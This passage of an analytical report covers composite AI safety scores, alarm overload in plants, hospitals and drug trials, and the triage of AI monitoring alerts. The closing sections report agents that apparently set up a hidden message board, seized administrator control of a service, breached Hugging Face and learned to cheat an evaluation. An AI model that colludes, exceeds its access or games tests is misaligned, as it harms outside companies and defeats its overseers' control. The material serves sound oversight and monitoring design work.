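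Ranking companies by their lowest grade would have made the index less informative. Existential safety was the weakest domain for every company, with D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind and F for the other six. Meta would have tied with Mistral, although Meta's overall score was four times as high.

The reviewers' grading sheets also contain some odd benchmark averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 0.87 on HELM Safety, a collection of five tests from Stanford University, despite scoring zero on one of them, the bias test BBQ. The 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests, and including the zero would reduce it to 0.70. The zero was probably a technical failure, since guessing among BBQ's three answers would score about 0.33. But Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing, and its average includes that score. Without it, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67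 to about 0.8.

On AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, Gemini's average is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. A weighted average cannot be lower than every score it combines, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different set of results. Readers can find such problems only because the Institute published the component scores as well as the averages.

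Grok 4.3 had the third-best benchmark average on the AI Dashboard, but the reviewers gave its developer, xAI, an F for current harms. That domain also covers privacy, real incidents, military use and other matters that the dashboard leaves out. Expert grading was useful here because no fixed formula could easily weigh a wrongful death against a test score.

Readers also learn little from a ranking about how good the best companies are. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored the safety policies of 12 developers. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, but would still miss almost half of what the assessors wanted.

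### AILuminate and Concordia AI's platform

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a chatbot an overall grade based on the share of its responses that break the consortium's rules. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 secret prompts and uses a group of AI models to judge which responses break the rules.

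A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other grades compare its violation rate with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models. "Very Good" means less than half the reference rate, "Good" roughly the same rate, "Fair" up to three times the rate, and "Poor" more than that. Because these grades are relative, a "Good" system may not be safe enough for a particular use.

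Combining all hazards into one grade can hide a higher failure rate in one of them. With 12,000 prompts, a chatbot could give 11 bad responses and still be rated "Excellent". If the prompts were divided equally among the hazards and all 11 bad responses concerned weapons, the failure rate for weapons would be 1.1%. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a careful reader could notice the problem. Judges' errors also matter at such low rates. If the judges wrongly marked one harmless response in 1,000 as a violation, a chatbot that gave no bad responses would still average 12 apparent violations and usually miss the top grade.

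Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, assesses four kinds of risk separately: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control. Its report for the third quarter of 2025, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers models from 15 developers. It scores each model's capability and safety in each area and tracks a Risk Index based on both.

Combining capability and safety in one index is sensible, because a weak model that answers every dangerous question may do less harm than a strong model that answers a few. But two different models can receive the same index. Suppose the index were capability multiplied by (100% − safety). A model with a capability of 90 and safety of 80% would then score 18, as would a model with a capability of 30 and safety of 40%. If someone removed the safeguards from both and their safety fell to zero, the first would score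 90 and the second 30. This difference matters especially for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can train the safeguards away.

Concordia AI reported that the highest Risk Index so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This maximum can only rise or stay the same. It tracks the riskiest model so far, which is useful for anyone worried about a single catastrophic release, but the typical model could have become safer in the meantime. Risk Index scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell in three of the four areas.

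These composites also share evidence. Concordia AI uses MASK as an early warning of loss of control, the Center for AI Safety averages it into the Risk Index, and the Future of Life Institute gives that index to its reviewers. A model that did badly on MASK could look worse in all three, and a reader might mistake one test for three independent warnings.

### The case for simple rules

A simple average of six tests is often at least as good as a score with elaborate weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared several ways to predict an outcome from a handful of scores. The simplest was to put the scores on a common scale, make sure that higher always meant better, and add them up with equal weights.

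In one comparison, people predicted the grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Weighting the ten facts equally gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights fitted statistically to some of the students gave only 0.57 when Dawes applied them to others, because the fitting had partly captured chance patterns. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, fitted weights gave a higher correlation than equal weights (0.46 versus 0.34), probably because there was much more data to estimate them from.

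AI developers don't have anywhere near 861 past catastrophes from which to estimate weights, so Dawes's results support using equal weights over an invented, complicated scheme. But his predictors all helped forecast one outcome and tended to rise and fall together, which makes the exact weights less important. Safety benchmarks often correlate only weakly, as Desai and colleagues found, so changing their weights can change the ranking a lot. Dawes could also check his scores against real outcomes, which no one can do with a combined safety score.

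Equal weighting also favors topics that are split into more benchmarks. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, has 17 benchmarks. Twelve cover risks to businesses, in areas such as data protection and bias, and the others include reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) and chemical and biological risks. A plain average of all 17 would give the business benchmarks 71% of the weight. Averaging within each area first would be better. Gray Swan publishes the underlying results, so readers can choose their own weights.

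Banking offers evidence about a rare and costly failure. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England examined about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006. Under international rules, regulators compared each bank's capital with its assets, weighting each type of asset by its estimated risk. The leverage ratio, a much simpler measure that compares capital with total assets without risk weights, better separated the banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived.

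The complicated rules had also become hard to check. Haldane and Madouros note that the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, was 30 pages long, while Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616. Banks could use their own models to estimate the risk weights, which gave them many ways to appear safer without holding more capital. An AI developer that chose its own weights for 100 evaluations would have a similar opportunity.

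One financial crisis does not prove that simple measures generally predict best. The leverage ratio may also have been informative partly because many banks outside North America had no binding limit on it, so they had little reason to manipulate it. If leverage were the only limit, a bank could replace safe assets with risky ones and still comply. Regulators eventually added a leverage limit to the risk-weighted requirements, and banks now have to meet both.

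### Gaming and lost detail

A developer can improve a composite score by working on whichever part is easiest to change. If Gemini 3.1 Pro refused hazardous virology questions as often as Opus 4.7 does, its score on the AI Dashboard would fall from 57.7 to 48.1 (lower is better), and it would rise from sixth place to fourth. The score would change by the same amount whether the model had learned to refuse dangerous questions in general or only those written in the style of the test.

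Composites are harder to game when they include tests that reward opposite behaviours. A model can improve its virology score by refusing every biology question, including a student's, but HELM Safety also contains XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Secret questions like AILuminate's also make gaming harder, although a developer can still train a model on similar ones.

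The loss of detail is harder to avoid, because a composite score is meant to simplify. A developer can at least publish the component results, their weights and how it treated missing results, so that others can rebuild the score. It should also choose the rule for combining results before seeing them. Otherwise it could try several reasonable rules and report only the most flattering score, which is another form of multiple testing.

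### Checking whether the verdict is fragile

The OECD's handbook advises anyone who builds a composite score to test how much the result depends on their choices. This means varying the weights, scaling, treatment of missing data, rule for combining scores and list of indicators, then reporting how much each rank changes. They can also try thousands of random combinations of these choices and show the range of ranks for each country, company or model.

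The table shows how leaving out one test at a time affects the results for the eight models on the AI Dashboard, using the May 2026 scores. Qwen's averages cover only the tests for which it had results.

| Model | Published average | Rank | Ranks when one test is left out | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 1 | 1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 3 | 2 to 5 | 90.1 |
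| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 56.3 | 5 | 3 to 7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 7 | 5 to 7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 8 | 8 | 100.0 |

Opus 4.7 always comes first and Mistral Large always comes last, so their positions do not depend on any single test. The order in the middle is much less certain. Qwen could be third or seventh, and a company choosing between Qwen and Gemini should look at the individual tests. Ranking the models by their worst score gives almost the same order as ranking them by their mean, apart from two ties. The conflict between Models A and B is therefore possible but not common, and a developer has to check its own results to know whether it applies.

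The check varies only the tests already in the index, so it cannot reveal a danger that none of them measures. It can also miss a conclusion that depends on two tests, because it leaves out only one at a time. Removing both the virology and overconfidence tests would put GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7, at 32.0 to 34.6.

A release decision needs a slightly different check because the developer is comparing one model with a limit. Suppose the limit is an average risk of 30. Model A passes with 24, but would fail if the fifth area counted for more than 29% of the total. If that area were biological weapons, many people would give it at least that much weight. The developer's leaders should then discuss that area's score of 80 directly and decide whether the safeguards there are good enough, rather than rely on the average.

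## Alarm overload in plants, hospitals and drug trials

Reviewers of a new model work through a fixed set of results, but monitoring staff receive alerts continuously and must respond before events get worse. People who run chemical plants, nurse intensive-care patients or oversee drug trials have had the same problem for decades. Inquiries and audits in these fields record how many warnings arrived, how many mattered, and sometimes what happened after someone reduced the number.

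### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and one of the two reactors began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones, and one operator told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events.

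Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during design that there might be too many alarms, but the President's Commission found that the problem was never resolved.

The panel was crowded on ordinary days too. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit. Operators who always see 52 lights learn that a lit alarm usually needs no action, and they can notice a new one only if they remember which were lit before. Even so, the Commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation. Watching the operators on a quiet day would not have revealed its worst faults, which appeared only in an accident.

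Too many alarms were only part of the problem. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours. The light would have been just as misleading with 10 alarms instead of 100. The accident therefore shows that an alarm flood can accompany a disaster, but not how much of the disaster it caused.

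### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Lightning had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. While the operators tried to restore normal operation, liquid filled a drum meant to keep it out of the flare system, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The liquid then broke a pipe, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

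An investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly and done nothing else, they would have had less than five seconds for each. Priorities were little help, because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms, about 1,775, were high priority.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other failures. The screens gave no overview of the process, engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. At both sites, operators needed more reliable measurements as well as fewer alarms.

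The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the total to a number that the operator can monitor effectively, both of which later became standard practice. It also recommends fitting drums of this kind with critical high-level alarms, so that the plant starts removing liquid before the drums overflow. A better set of alarms may therefore need some new ones, even if it is much smaller overall.

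### Limits on alarm rates

Two documents set numerical limits based on these lessons. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. Their main limits are similar, and the table gives those in ISA-18.2.

| Measure, for one operator | Limit |
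|---|---|
| Average rate that is very likely acceptable | About 150 alarms a day, or 1 every 10 minutes |
| Highest average rate that is manageable | About 300 a day, or 2 every 10 minutes |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Less than 1% |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The two operators at Milford Haven received alarms at a rate of 250 every ten minutes. That was 125 each, more than 12 times the level at which an alarm flood begins. EEMUA 191 describes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as definitely excessive.

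The separate limit on floods is necessary because an average can hide them. A plant that has 130 alarms on a normal day and one flood of 275 alarms a month averages about 139 a day, which is within the acceptable range. Its operators would still be unable to keep up during the 11 minutes of the flood. A developer that reports only the average number of alerts per day could miss the same problem.

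These limits come mainly from industry experience and from operators' reports of what they can handle, so they are better treated as design targets than as measurements of when people fail. They also assume that an operator can respond to most alarms quickly. Someone who has to read a long transcript before judging an alert would need a much lower limit.

To meet the limits, a plant reviews its alarms one at a time, which engineers call rationalisation. For each alarm, a team of operators and engineers writes down the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it, and what will happen if the operator doesn't act. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm. The plant can still record the signal or show it on a screen.

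Engineers then stop the remaining alarms from repeating. A delay prevents an alarm from sounding until a condition has lasted for a set time. A deadband prevents an alarm from switching on and off as a reading hovers around the limit. A temperature alarm might start at 130 degrees and stop only when the temperature falls below 125. The control system can also suppress alarms that follow from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm downstream of a pump that an operator has switched off.

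### Alarms in intensive care

Alarm overload is worse in hospitals, because each patient has a monitor that manufacturers set to sound at the slightest sign of danger. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients.

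The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The hospital had limited audible alarms to those it considered clinically important, but these still numbered 381,560, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would have heard one about every four minutes. Under the standard for plant operators, one person can manage at most two alarms every ten minutes.

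Four nurses with doctorates then judged whether 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms were true. They compared the heart signals with blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. For 300 of the alarms, two nurses gave separate ratings, and they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a moderate rhythm that starts in the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
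| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts there) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause (no heartbeat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm that starts in the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat for about five seconds) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (uncoordinated quivering) | 158 | 32.3% |
| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the electrode readings, accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. That patient cannot explain most of the high false rate, because even if every one of their alarms was false, about 80% of everyone else's were false too. A more important limitation is that the 12,671 alarms were only about 3% of the audible ones, so the 88.8% false rate does not necessarily apply to the rest.

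The overall rate also doesn't show that accuracy varied by alarm type. Two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that kills within minutes, were real. A nurse who had learned from experience that nine in ten alarms are false would badly underestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm was real.

A true alarm may still require no action. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, including false ones, about one in 300 was both true and clearly in need of treatment.

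The other 299 alarms were not necessarily useless, because when an episode begins, nobody knows whether it will stop after five seconds or continue until the patient dies. Making the alarm wait 30 seconds would prevent most alarms for brief episodes, but it would also delay help for patients in real danger.

Some alarms were much easier to remove. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and none of its 4,361 alarms was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had made the alarm audible. Returning to the default would have silenced a third of the alarms the nurses reviewed.

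A one-minute delay would also have worked well for alarms about the ST segment, a part of the heart signal that can reveal a shortage of blood to the heart. The medical criterion is a change lasting at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms in the one unit that used them were shorter. The delay would have reduced that unit's ST alarms from 200 a day to about 17.

Other alarms continued because nobody adjusted the monitor to the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130, and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the irregular-rhythm alarm. But a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms a day has little time to adjust them, so the overload may partly sustain itself.

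### What happened when hospitals changed the settings

A high alarm count harms patients only if it makes staff respond worse. In the best-known case, a patient died at a prestigious American hospital in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that other deaths have been attributed to alarm fatigue, and that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarms a national goal in 2014.

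For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but nurses who heard more alarms may also have been busier. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes several patients' alarms sounding at once, which forces even an alert nurse to leave some of them waiting.

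*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* describes the link between alarm load and alarm fatigue as generally accepted but of unknown size. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes changes to the alarms on one cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and removed a middle level of alarm that sounded and then stopped by itself. Alarms for conditions that mattered now continued until a member of staff dealt with them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967.

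The hospital recorded no harm from missed heart problems during the six-week pilot, and emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped fell by half. The fall in alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in emergencies could easily be. A unit that averages four such emergencies in a period will have two or fewer about 24% of the time by chance, and the pilot had no comparison unit. The pilot is good evidence that a hospital can remove most of its alarms without an obvious increase in harm, but weak evidence that doing so saves lives.

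### Safety reports on experimental cancer drugs

In drug trials, the warnings are written reports, mostly from companies that would rather send too many than too few. A company testing a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an expedited report when a patient has a serious, unexpected adverse event that the drug is suspected of causing. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives the deadline as 15 days, or seven if the event is fatal. The company also sends the report to the doctors running the trial.

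A single report is often impossible to interpret. If an elderly patient in a cancer trial has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or the patient may have had one anyway. In a trial where 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 do not, if each group has 20 heart attacks, the drug probably did not cause them. If the treated group has 40 and the other group has 20, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, and the FDA should investigate. The individual reports would look the same in both cases, so the FDA can find the problem only by comparing the groups.

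FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) was meant to make safety reports fewer and more useful. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) explains that, under the rule, companies should not send expedited reports of individual cases when there is little reason to believe that the drug was responsible. They should analyse such events together instead.

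The rule did not work as intended. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited 160 randomly chosen reports that the agency's cancer office had received in 2015. Only 38 met all three conditions for an expedited report, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients whether or not they took the drug. That left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample. More than half of the 160 described side effects that the company had already listed in its documents about the drug.

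With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports was probably between 9% and 20%, so the conclusion holds despite the small sample. The office received an average of 17,686 reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 71 per working day. If the audited year was typical, about ten of those 71 were informative. Reading a year's reports at 15 minutes each would take about 4,400 hours, more than two full-time jobs, and doctors at the trial sites would also have to read many of them.

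The number of reports per drug application rose slightly after the rule. Eight months after it took effect, most companies that answered a survey had not changed their approach. CTTI issued recommendations in 2013. But in *Sponsors’ and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety*, Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) still described most reports as uninformative.

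Jarow and colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of legal liability and unclear thresholds for reporting events in aggregate, according to Mezher. Fear of liability can give companies an incentive to over-report. If sending a report costs a company $500 and wrongly omitting one costs it $5 million, the company should send any report with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering. If the recipients spend another $5,000 reading it, the sensible cutoff based on everyone's costs is about 1 in 900. The company doesn't pay the recipients' costs, so it has little reason to use the higher cutoff. AI developers could do the same if regulators punished omissions but never objected to irrelevant material.

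The binding rule came before the audit, and later changes have mostly been to guidance. In December 2025, the FDA announced final versions of two guides that replaced its 2012 advice (FDA, 2025). *Sponsor Responsibilities* (FDA, 2025), the guide for companies, revises the advice on analysing events together, so that fewer people need to learn which patients received the drug, and updates the instructions for electronic reports. Companies may use a different method if it satisfies the law. The FDA did not attribute these changes to the audit, and it is too early to know whether they have reduced the number of uninformative reports.

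*Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) lists serious events that doctors should anticipate in lung cancer patients, so that companies would not have to decide each time whether an event was unusual. After a successful pilot, the FDA also planned to receive safety reports digitally, which makes them easier to sort but also easier to send. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA perspective on safety reporting of serious adverse events* describes the hope that the digital format would help reviewers find real safety signals and identify uninformative reports.

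### The steps of alarm management

The three fields use different names for their remedies, but an organisation could follow the same steps in any of them.

1. Define the response. For each alarm, write down who should act, what they should do and how long they have. "Investigate" is acceptable only if it says what to look for and when to stop.
2. Delete alarms that call for no response. The information can go into a log or a periodic report, as accelerated ventricular rhythm could have gone into a silent message.
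3. Rank the rest by consequence and by the time available to act. Few alarms should have the highest priority.
4. Suppress duplicates. Delays and deadbands stop one alarm from repeating, and grouping combines alarms with a common cause. In a drug trial, this means comparing the groups of patients instead of reporting each anticipated heart attack.
5. Audit what the system suppressed. Keep every deleted or grouped signal long enough to find out whether any of them mattered.

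The ranking needs both factors because the worst danger is not always the most urgent. For example, one alarm might warn of a huge loss in an hour and take 15 minutes to resolve, while another warns of a moderate loss in ten minutes and takes five. The operator can prevent both losses only by handling the second alarm first, because resolving the first would take longer than the ten minutes available for the second.

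Grouping alarms can hide a second fault that looks like a consequence of the first. If a pump stops and a pipe also bursts, the control system may suppress the low-flow alarm as an expected result of the stopped pump. One safeguard is to suppress the expected alarms for a limited time, then sound them if the flow has not recovered after the pump restarts.

The audit is the step organisations are most likely to do badly, because a random sample reveals little about rare events. As with tests for dangerous answers, 300 checks that find nothing show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The Boston unit suppressed about 78,000 alarms a week, so a 1% rate would mean 780 suppressed alarms a week that mattered. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 mattered, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 and find none that did.

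Starting with the harm is usually more efficient. The hospital can review the few hours before every cardiac arrest for a suppressed alarm that would have given staff useful warning. At the San Francisco hospital, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, so one person could have reviewed all of them. This method misses harm that nobody noticed, so the hospital should still check a small random sample.

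### Which remedies improved outcomes

The evidence is much stronger for smaller numbers of alarms than for fewer deaths or accidents.

| Remedy | Effect on the number of warnings | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wider limits and no self-cancelling alarms in Boston | 89% fewer audible alarms | No harm from missed alarms recorded, but one unit and no comparison group |
| One-minute delay for ST alarms in San Francisco | Would have removed 91% | Not tested |
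| Silent messages for accelerated ventricular rhythm in San Francisco | Would have removed a third of the reviewed alarms | Not tested, but no arrests were associated with these alarms |
| Alarm limits and rationalisation in industry | Often large reductions at individual plants | No controlled comparison of accident rates |
| The FDA's 2010 rule | A slight increase in reports | Unknown |

Industry may never have better evidence on whether alarm management prevents major accidents, because they are so rare. If a plant had a major accident once every 1,000 years and alarm management halved that risk, researchers would need to observe about 47,000 plant-years with alarm management and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could instead run a simulator study, which takes days, to measure how quickly operators find a fault. The result would be less convincing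 than an accident rate but more relevant than a count of alarms.

The lack of outcome evidence matters less for some remedies than for others. Silencing an alarm carries little risk if guidelines recommend no treatment for the condition it detects. Widening a limit or adding a delay can hide a real emergency, so a hospital should ask for better evidence before doing either. The FDA's experience shows that a remedy can also fail because the people who send reports do not adopt it, even when the people who receive them agree on it.

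All of these remedies depend on knowing what can go wrong. Cardiologists know what ventricular fibrillation looks like, how long a patient can survive it and what to do. Refinery engineers know that a drum can overflow. Frontier AI developers have no comparable list of failures and few serious incidents to learn from. An alert with no defined response may be useless, or it may be the first sign of something nobody has seen. A developer should therefore be more reluctant than a hospital to delete such an alert, and should send it to a specialist who is not on call.

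A failure record is useful only if it reaches the people on duty. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer had analysed how a small leak could mislead a reactor's operators. His analysis reached the reactor's manufacturer and the nuclear regulator, but the President's Commission found that nobody had notified the companies that ran the plants.

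## Sorting alerts and test transcripts from AI models

About one in nine of the heart-rhythm alarms that nurses reviewed in San Francisco was real. A monitor for AI transcripts could be far more accurate than those bedside monitors and still produce a larger share of false alarms, because serious events are much rarer among AI runs than among intensive-care patients.

### How rare events swamp reviewers

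Suppose a developer's models complete a million runs a week, and ten involve something serious, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. An automated monitor reads every run. It detects 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% are real. At ten minutes each, the alerts take 168 hours to read, which is more than four people can do in a 40-hour week.

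If *p* is the share of runs that are serious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the monitor's precision is

*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *p* is this small, better detection hardly changes the workload, because even perfect detection would add only one real alert a week, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts and raise precision to 8%.

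Low precision also makes careless reviewing hard to notice. Someone who dismissed all 1,009 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time. A manager should therefore mix in examples known to be real problems and count how many the reviewer recognises.

### What a second filter loses

The developer could put a second filter, probably another AI model, between the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose it keeps 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

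| Stage | Serious runs | Harmless runs | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 166,667 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Kept by the filter | 7.2 | 50 | 9.5 |

Reviewers now have about 57 alerts, seven of them real, and can read them in little more than a day. But the filter also discards about two real alerts a week. The monitor had already missed one serious run, so nearly three of the ten never reach a person.

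Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many reviewers there are. One person with 40 hours and no filter could read 240 of the 1,009 alerts and would find about two serious runs. With the filter, the same person would find seven. A team that can read all 1,009 alerts would save 159 hours by filtering but miss 1.8 serious runs, which is about 88 hours saved for each run missed. Spending those 88 hours would be worthwhile if the missed run were an agent attacking a hospital.

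A developer can recover some of the loss by using the filter to rank alerts instead of deleting them. The reviewer with 40 hours reads the top 57 first, then spends the remaining 30 hours on a random selection of the other 952. The random selection should find another serious run about every three weeks and give the developer some evidence of whether the filter keeps 80% of real alerts.

A filter that keeps 80% of real alerts overall could still discard every alert about one kind of incident, and the developer could then miss every case of that kind. If the filter discards real alerts at random instead, at least one alert from an incident that involves several runs will probably get through.

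### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes several occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | Who saw the signal | What they learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had gone online without permission | Training and evaluation continued |
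| 27 June | On-call staff, after a security tool raised an alert | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using an internal software service as a message board and a way into the network | Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after the service had failed | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and added protections, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
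| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Accounts linked to the service were behaving unusually | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was one of those it failed to act on. Staff investigated it, traced it to the right evaluation and decided to let the evaluation continue. Overload may still have contributed, if having too many other alerts made them rush that decision.

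Unclear ownership explains more of the delay in escalating the message board. One team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer might expect strange network activity from a test of hacking skills, while an alignment researcher might worry more that agents in separate runs had started to cooperate.

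OpenAI's remedies fit this explanation. The company plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response and who can pause the work. The team that made the May observation might have escalated it further if it had known whom to tell.

Gaps in monitoring also played a part. OpenAI had long monitored models' written reasoning, but mostly when staff used them for coding and much less in research. The company says its expanded monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although it is easier to design a monitor for an incident after studying it. The June alert had already come two weeks before the breach, so an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

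### The 30-minute rule

In June, OpenAI staff responding to the alert considered whether they had to stop the evaluation. Under a rule adopted after the breach, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show in time that a severe alert is false. The June responders could not have shown this, because their own investigation had confirmed the alert.

The rule might still have missed the June alert. It covers only pages about the most severe problems, and OpenAI described it as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning. The June alert came from a network security tool, so someone would have had to recognise it as severe and send it through the same process.

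CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. In August, the company described notification within 30 minutes as a goal and left it to staff to pause the work. It was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, a safeguard that matters most overnight, when the person on call may be asleep.

One person can assess only three alerts in half an hour, so they can meet the deadline only if few arrive together. If the 1,009 weekly alerts arrived at random times, four or more would arrive in 35% of half-hour periods. With 57 alerts a week, that would happen about once every two years.

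Alerts from cooperating agents would be correlated, though. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board. If each had set off one alert, reviewers would have had 200 hours of reading about a single event. To meet a deadline like this, reviewers therefore need related alerts to be grouped, as refineries do.

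The investigators also found that within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the evaluation. A weekly review of transcripts would have been too slow to interrupt them.

### Anthropic's search of its evaluations

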